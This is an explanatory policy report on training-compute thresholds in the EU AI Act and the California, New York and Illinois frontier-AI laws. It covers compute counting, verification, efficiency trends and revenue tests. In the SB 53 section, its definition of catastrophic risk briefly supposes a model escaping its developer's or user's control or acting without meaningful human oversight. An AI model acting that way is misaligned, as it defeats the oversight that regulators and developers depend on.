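| Training the small model | 6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes |

The small model's total is about 8.6 × 10²⁴, just below the higher cut-off. If the developer published the data, the total would fall to 4.8 × 10²³, because the Commission does not count the compute used to produce synthetic data that anyone can obtain. It excludes this compute because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, so few developers would do it only to lower the total.

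Including Llama's own training would bring the total to 4.7 × 10²⁵. But the developer could make dozens of small models from Llama, and counting the same large training run for each would put all of them in the strict band, however limited they were. The exclusion avoids these false alarms, but it also lets a small model gain some of a large model's ability without the compute that produced that ability counting toward its total.

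Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly updates the model or depends on its current state. They would exclude the computation used to generate most synthetic data, because other developers could reuse the data, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble includes this computation. Both approaches would count the games that the program AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn Go. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and learning from it only about 10¹¹, so a count without the games would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute.

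Developers can also combine the weights of several models. If ten models each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a model built from all of them could count as 10²⁶ FLOP if their compute is added together, or 10²⁵ if only the largest is counted. The Commission adds the compute used to train all the combined models. Erben and colleagues prefer the smaller figure where a developer uses existing models as components of a new one, because combining models adds less capability than training one model with the same total compute. They acknowledge that a developer could use this counting method to hide compute.

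### Checking declared figures

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The requests do not establish that any company broke the rules.

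The easiest way to check a declared total is to compare the hardware and parameter estimates. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence of misreporting. A company that understated its tokens and chip-hours by the same proportion would pass this check. Electricity use provides another check, though much of the data also comes from the company.

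Cloud companies' billing and performance records would be harder to falsify. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and some AI developers are part of the same company as their cloud supplier. The Commission could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but this would not distinguish efficient developers from dishonest ones.

A provider that declares nothing is harder to catch. Regulators could keep a list of the world's largest groups of chips or require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers. Either measure would need cooperation from other governments. Employees who know about an undeclared training run may be the better source, and the Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them.

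### Raising or lowering the line

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the higher threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the current threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold instead. Suppose the compute needed for a particular capability halves every year. A model that needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would need 10²⁵ in 2026. By 2027, an equally capable model would need only 5 × 10²⁴ and would fall in the middle band. A regulator that wants to cover every model able to help with a serious cyberattack, for example, would have to keep lowering the threshold.

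The main argument for raising the threshold is that the regulator has limited staff. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. If the AI Office could examine 20 models thoroughly and 100 were above the threshold, it would have to neglect most of them or examine them all superficially. By October 2026 the Commission already faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Lowering the threshold would add to the regulator's work and bring in many older models. Another argument for raising it is that society may adapt to a capability, for instance by using AI to defend against attacks, so that models with that capability need less supervision.

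The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a dangerous model does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. The scores given to the world's largest banks have a similar weakness because they are also relative. Erben and colleagues propose that the Commission individually designate smaller models that pose systemic risks. This avoids lowering the threshold for all models, but the Commission would have to find the risky ones itself.

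### Fixed and moving cut-offs

No complete count of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP exists, because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, had identified more than 30 by June 2025, from 12 developers. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were expected to pass that threshold in the following months. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000, too wide to help the AI Office decide how many people to hire.

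Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made longer forecasts for different kinds of cut-off.

| Cut-off | Forecast number of models |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103–306 in total by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45–148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14–16 new ones a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The ranges for the fixed thresholds are 90 per cent confidence intervals, while the last row gives median forecasts. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above either fixed threshold to grow every year. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would therefore reduce the Commission's workload for a time, but the Commission would have to raise it again to keep the number of new models above it near 20.

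Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The threshold would then rise automatically as the largest run grew. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. If a competitor then used 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶.

Under this system, a developer planning a model could not be sure which band the model would fall into. Companies might also announce or conceal a large run to move the line. A relative line could also miss developers who reach the same capabilities with less compute, because it depends only on the size of the largest run.

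Regular reviews would give developers more warning. If reviews were six months apart, the Commission would need to allow for compute roughly doubling between them, and it could publish its expected range for the next threshold. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body of experts, which could react faster to a breakthrough. However, it would give less certainty to developers, whose training runs can last up to six months.

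Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold by April 2026, but that it had not committed to doing so. He describes the threshold as based on 2023 technology, and the dispute as a choice between keeping up with the market and making the law predictable. In July the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but left those for general-purpose models on schedule.

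In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep pace. She pointed to advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the Act's enforcement. The panel could help the Commission choose a new threshold, but it cannot settle whether the threshold should follow the leading models or a fixed level of danger.

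### Counting users as well as compute

Training compute does not measure how many people use a model. In another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose *reach*, the number of people who interact directly with a model, as a further criterion. They are mainly concerned with bias. A slight political slant may have little effect on one person but could shift public opinion if millions use the same model, even if that model is not especially capable. Röttger and colleagues think harms from reach are almost certainly already happening, though probably less severe than the worst harms from advanced capabilities.

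The Act partly supports this idea. Its preamble says systemic risk increases with reach, and Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Röttger and colleagues would count people instead. Companies that give many people access to models would report each month how many people had sent more than a few requests to each model, and the regulator would add up each model's figures across companies.

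A company that sells access to its model to other businesses might count an app's operator as one customer even if the app has a million users, so the operator would report its users too. This would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. They reject download counts because these do not measure how many people use a model, and surveys because most people do not know which version they are using. They suggest collecting reports for several months before choosing a cut-off, which they expect to be in the millions of users.

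It is less clear that the strict band's duties would help. Protecting a model's weights from theft would not reduce political bias, although providers could include bias in their risk assessments. The Act also defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, a definition that fits a popular but mediocre model poorly. More providers would face the duties, and the AI Office would need staff who understand social effects as well as dangerous capabilities. Reach could supplement the compute threshold but could not give the same early warning.

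## How well training compute tracks capability and risk

Training compute can give early warning of a dangerous model, but it predicts danger only indirectly. More compute usually makes a model more capable, and people can usually do more harm with a more capable model. Either relationship can fail on its own. A developer can use a huge amount of compute to train a mediocre model, and a very capable model may do little harm if few people can use it.

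Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, compute correlates with *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. Each step adds error. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51 and the R-squared about 0.26.

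Developers can predict loss from compute fairly well, using formulas called *scaling laws* that they fit to earlier training runs. Abilities are harder to predict. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it completes the task 82 per cent of the time. Steady progress on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) adds that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Coding performance has risen predictably with compute, but many other abilities have not.

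### Test scores of 809 models

The most detailed evidence on compute and capability comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then estimated this equation:

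ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where y is a model's score, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period effect captures improvements that developers share over time, and the developer effect captures a company's own methods and data. The model effect is whatever remains. According to the equation, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would raise a score of 30 per cent to about 49 per cent.

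Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores and model effects explained 47 per cent. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45 per cent.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the most advanced models. This figure is a share of a single model's predicted performance, whereas the 32 per cent is a share of the differences among hundreds of models. They added up the terms of their equation separately for the best model in their data from the first year, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute made up 77 per cent of the total for Llama 2 and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

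After controlling for developer and release date, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much performance from one unit of compute as those at the 10th percentile would have got from 41. In the equation, that 41-fold difference corresponds to about 1.3 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the estimated compute of Llama 2, which corresponds to 2.9. Compute can therefore outweigh efficiency when one model used thousands of times more of it than another, but efficiency decides which model performs better when they used similar amounts.

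A regulator's cut-off often has to separate models of similar size. By these estimates, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP could be as capable as an inefficient one from the same company trained with 10²⁵. The first would be near the bottom of the European Union's middle band and the second at the edge of the strict one.

Compute may explain more than 32 per cent of the differences between models that developers train from scratch. Around 770 of the models on the main leaderboard derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues usually gave each derived model the compute figure of its base, and compute cannot explain differences between models given the same figure.

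The frontier result is less certain because it depends on which models count as the leaders. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in the data, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months before. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate of more than 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, at least 12 times Llama 2's total. Starting from GPT-4 would make the growth in compute much smaller.

The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is also an outside estimate. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies only about a tenth as much. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without such estimates, DeepSeek's V3 became the best remaining model, and compute still contributed the most, adding 1.5 to the log-odds. But their figure for V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seems to count all of the model's parameters instead of the small share it uses for each token. With the correct figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴,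 compute would add about 0.5 out of a total gain of 1.8.

The data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When Mertens and colleagues included these models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

### A fixed capability needs less compute each year

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute over time:

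compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ rᵗ

where r is the yearly improvement. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that originally needed 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Years later | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model matching one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be well inside the EU's middle band after three years. At a sixfold rate, it would be below 10²³ FLOP, where the rules for general-purpose models usually do not apply. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 prices. Training an equally capable model three years later would cost about $260,000 at the threefold rate or $32,000 at the sixfold rate, even if chips became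 no cheaper.

The actual rate is uncertain. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last of their three periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, with a range of about twofold to sixfold from statistical error in the period effect alone.

The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. For the 122 models from major developers, the same method gives a total improvement of only 2.2 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. For the larger half of those models, it gives about 51 times. In the full sample, all of the gain came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, so a yearly average may be a poor guide to any particular year.

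Another way to measure the rate is to find the smallest model that reaches a given score. Among major developers, the compute needed for 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in at most a little over two years, or at least sixfold a year. If smaller developers are included, the fall is almost 8,000-fold. This method picks out the most efficient models, so it gives higher rates than an average would.

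It also leaves out some of the compute behind those models. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Its figure appears to cover only that last stage. This is a fair measure of the compute another developer would need if the larger model were already available, but not of the compute needed to start from scratch.

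A score of 15 per cent is also very low for a modern model. Nobody knows whether the compute needed for a dangerous ability, such as finding new software vulnerabilities, falls at the same rate.

### More capability from later training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pre-training*. They then make it more useful through *post-training*, for example with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training.

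Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that spends $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies from test to test.

OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but it did better at many useful tasks, including coding. No earlier GPT model had used less than the one before it. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 as a whole because it also ran many experiments.

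GPT-5 was part of a wider change that made training compute a poor way to rank the leading models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth came from one of the larger runs but did not clearly outperform its competitors' best models.

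Even so, pre-training probably still worked. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months, to estimate how performance rises with compute when methods barely change. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted. But an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 probably improved as much as its compute would predict, while other developers had found ways to improve their models with less compute.

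The EU's fixed threshold covers both larger and smaller models as long as their training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. But a threshold tied to the largest training run could miss the most efficient of the leading models.

Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months, and any further growth would require much larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute used to be small enough to ignore, but regulators will have to count it even if total compute rises again.

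Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a small model can gain abilities from a large one without repeating the large model's training. Hooker lists distillation among the techniques that have made small models much better for their size.

### Computation at run time

A user can also get more from a finished model by using more compute on each question. The model can reason at greater length, or answer many times so that the user can pick the best attempt. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a way into a computer system on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Repeated attempts are more useful for hacking, where the attacker can easily see which one succeeded, than for designing a chemical weapon, where checking each answer may require a laboratory.

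*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that run-time compute could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. But the gains tend to level off, and getting past each plateau takes research. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times as much compute might not be able to use most of it well.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the since-revoked US executive order of 2023, and the United Kingdom's voluntary code. None of them ties a duty to run-time compute. American limits on chip exports do restrict it, because the same chips can train or run a model, but they impose no duties on the model's developer.

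Adding run-time compute to the training total would not work well. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, so 71 billion answers would add up to about 10²⁵ FLOP. A hacker who had the same model write 10 million tokens would use only 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A popular homework helper would therefore cross a threshold on total use long before the hacker did. A threshold on compute per question would track the danger more closely, but it would apply to how someone uses a model, which officials could not check before release.

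### From capability to harm

A capable model does not necessarily cause much harm. Suppose two companies each use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train equally capable models, and 1,000 people want to use each model to plan an attack. With a model's full help, each person has a one-in-500 chance of succeeding. One company runs its model on its own computers and blocks 95 per cent of these people. The other publishes its model's weights, so users can remove the safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 for the first model and 2 for the second.

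Hooker points out that under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. Safety training also uses compute, so making a model safer can push it over the threshold.

Access can also change after release. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that abilities first seen in the leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Even if the original developer keeps improving its safeguards, they don't apply to similar models on other people's machines.

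The training data matter too, especially in biology. The revoked US executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Hooker reports that one model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that amount without appearing much more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools, which depend more on data quality and need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models.

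Society's defences affect the danger as well. Heim and Koessler also mention the number and skill of malicious users and how well institutions cope with emergencies. All of these can change while a model's training compute stays the same.

A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but more people may also rely on it for important work, so it could cause either fewer accidents or more. Heim and Koessler found no data showing which effect is larger. Harm has no equivalent of a test score, so evidence on the link between capability and harm is much weaker than the evidence from the 809 models. Some companies test directly for dangerous abilities instead of inferring them from compute, but those tests do not measure how people will use a model.

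### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, to choose which models developers and regulators should examine more closely. They do not think compute should decide which safeguards a model needs, and would have test results determine most of them. They would also keep most other AI rules, such as those on discrimination in hiring, independent of compute.

Defenders of compute thresholds rely on practical advantages as much as on the correlation with risk. Developers know how much compute a model will use early on, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, so a threshold at that level spares most start-ups and universities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a filter, every new model might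 need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which small companies could least afford.

Hooker concludes that thresholds as governments have set them are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed number, and that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on her essay, contrasts compute with birth weight, which doctors use to identify babies who need extra care. Birth weight has a well-documented relationship with harm, and its distribution barely changes from year to year. Cohere develops AI models, so it had an interest in how governments set thresholds, and Hooker led its research lab at the time.

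Later evidence supports much of her argument about small models. The 41-fold spread in efficiency and the 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a fixed score both suggest that a fixed threshold will miss more capable models over time. The data also give no obvious reason to set the threshold at 10²⁵. Mertens and colleagues found that a smooth curve fits the relationship between compute and test scores well, with no sudden jump to serve as a natural cut-off.

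Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks, because she often compares models by their number of parameters rather than their training compute. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with about a twenty-second of the parameters. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, against about 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute. Llama still did better with clearly less compute, but the difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in parameters.

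Her complaint that governments had not explained how to count operations is also weaker now that the European Commission has published detailed guidelines. The apparent error in V3's figure shows why such guidance was needed.

Some parts of Heim and Koessler's paper have held up better than others. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Within months, reasoning methods had begun to cut the pre-training needed for a given performance to about a tenth, a reduction that would take about two years if efficiency improved threefold each year. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because post-training usually took about 1 per cent as much. The EU counts both, which now looks like the better choice.

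They were closer on the size of the effect. They cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, a range that includes Epoch AI's tenfold figure. They doubted that such methods would let a model skip several generations of scaling. A tenfold saving does not contradict this, because each full generation of GPT models had used about 100 times the compute of the one before.

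Much of the disagreement is about what the filter should find. If regulators want to see new abilities when they first appear, they need to examine the most advanced models, and most of these still require a lot of compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds only for this purpose and leaves open what to do as the same abilities spread to smaller models. If regulators want to find every model that can help with a serious attack, a fixed compute threshold will do worse each year.

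In a two-stage system, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. If the filter catches a harmless model, tests can clear it, and the main loss is the cost of the tests. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody may test it at all. This favours a low threshold, within the limits of what the regulator's staff can handle. Heim and Koessler suggest setting it at about a tenth of the level today's models would justify, to allow for later improvements in post-training, but reasoning methods alone would have used up that margin.

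Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one that selects the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models on an index of several measures. This would keep the selection up to date, but the number of models selected would depend on how many others came out. The leaderboard that Mertens and colleagues used lists more than 4,000 models, many of them small variations on others. The top 5 per cent would be more than 200 models, and further trivial variations would increase that number. Officials would also need test results for all the models before they could rank them, so they could not use the index before training, as they can with compute.

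Another possibility is to adjust compute for efficiency:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a reference model

A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that was ten times as efficient as the reference would count as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would correct for drift, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it because the result depends on which test they use to measure efficiency. Mertens and colleagues' results support this objection. Shared progress over the period was 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro but 11-fold on a mathematics test, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Depending on the test, a developer could be above the threshold or far below it.

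## Company revenue and size as a second test in AI law

Three American states use training compute to decide which AI companies to regulate, and revenue to decide how heavily. In the findings of SB 53, which became law in September 2025, California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

### The two tests in California's SB 53

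AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's higher threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, so a company's duties can begin before the model exists.

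A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and any other company under the same control, so a corporation can't avoid the test by training its model in a small subsidiary. The revenue can come from any business, so a supermarket chain with more than $500 million in grocery sales that year would count as large if it trained a frontier model.

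Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

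| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public report when releasing a model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | The same, and about following its own safety framework |
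| Protect whistleblowers who work on safety incidents | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, reviewed every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Normally every three months |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million for each violation |

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report a safety incident, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under the Act if it doesn't. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Sparing a small company the cost of writing a safety framework makes some sense, but an incident report is short and costs little to write. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

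Earlier versions of the bill covered more companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, legislators amended the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

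### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that defined large developers by their spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Legislators had already removed third-party audits from the bill, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports.

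Illinois brought audits back when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making the state the first to require them of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and safety framework requirements start a year later.

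Under the engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one Pritzker signed, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

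| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue line | More than $500 million in the previous year | The same | The same |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
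| Added duties for large developers | Framework and risk summaries | The same, plus a registration statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | The same, plus a yearly registration statement, a share of the regulator's costs and a yearly audit |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
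| Review | Yearly advice on the definitions, first due by January 2027 | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended changes | Yearly report from 2029, with any recommended changes |

The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended. California's start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois's registration, penalty and review details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms the audits and the 72-hour deadline in the signed law. In all three states, developers must warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

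The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that can incur them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Under the EU's AI Act, the second company could owe up to $600 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The American laws may depend more on publicity than on penalties, since a company must publish its framework and publicly explain why it made any changes.

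None of the three laws has a designation power or adjusts its $500 million cut-off for inflation. New York's regulator can consider further reporting requirements, but changing the cut-offs in any of these states requires a new law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Four invented developers

The following companies are all invented.

| Developer | Compute for its largest model | Revenue last year | Band in all three states |
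|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | Frontier developer |
| Online retailer | 8 × 10²⁵ | $80 billion | Outside |
| Small software firm | 10²³, added to another company's open model of 2 × 10²⁶ | $3 million | Probably outside |

The established company belongs in the strict band because its model is probably among the most capable and it can easily afford an audit. But only its revenue separates it from the band below. If it earned $450 million with the same model, the law would no longer require it to have a safety framework.

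The start-up is in the lighter band because of its revenue, although its model may be almost as dangerous. Ability to pay does not really justify this either. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, its training run cost around $140 million. A company that raised that much from investors can afford to write a safety framework, but a revenue test does not count investment. New York's original spending test would have treated this start-up as large.

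The online retailer could afford every duty in the table but has none of them, because its model is below the compute line. This result matches the risk only as well as compute does. If the retailer's engineers are unusually efficient, its model could be more capable than the start-up's. In the EU, the same model would be in the strict band, because its compute is eight times the higher threshold.

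The software firm's status depends on how the laws count training done by another company. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. The firm used a thousandth of that. The Illinois bill words the definition differently, and a lawyer could argue that a modified model's total includes the compute used to train the original. That reading would have the odd result of making every hobbyist who fine-tuned a large open model a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models.

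Leaving out the software firm makes sense given what it can afford, but has little to do with risk. The firm could remove the open model's safeguards with far less than 10²³ operations. The original developer would still have its own duties, but nobody would have to report on the altered version.

The compute line is easier to avoid than the revenue line. A company that has never trained a frontier model could stop its next run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ line, and have no duties under these laws, probably with only a slight loss of capability. To stay under the revenue line, a company would have to turn customers away. Suppose the extra duties for large developers cost $5 million a year. A company with a 20 per cent profit margin would recover that from $25 million of additional sales, so a fast-growing company would have little reason to stay at $499 million.

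### Developers, costs, models and impact

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published three months before SB 53 became law, compares four kinds of threshold. These differ in when a company can know whether it meets them and in what they are useful for.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the company can know | Suitable aim |
|---|---|---|---|
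| The developer | Revenue or number of employees | Before training | Sparing small companies |
| Cost | Training compute | Roughly, before training | Choosing which models to examine |
| The model | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Once the model exists | Catching dangerous abilities |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Addressing large-scale disruption |

Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of thresholds based on the developer's size alone, partly because a company with few employees can build a very capable model. They find compute the most attractive measure of cost, but think policymakers should combine it with something else for most purposes.

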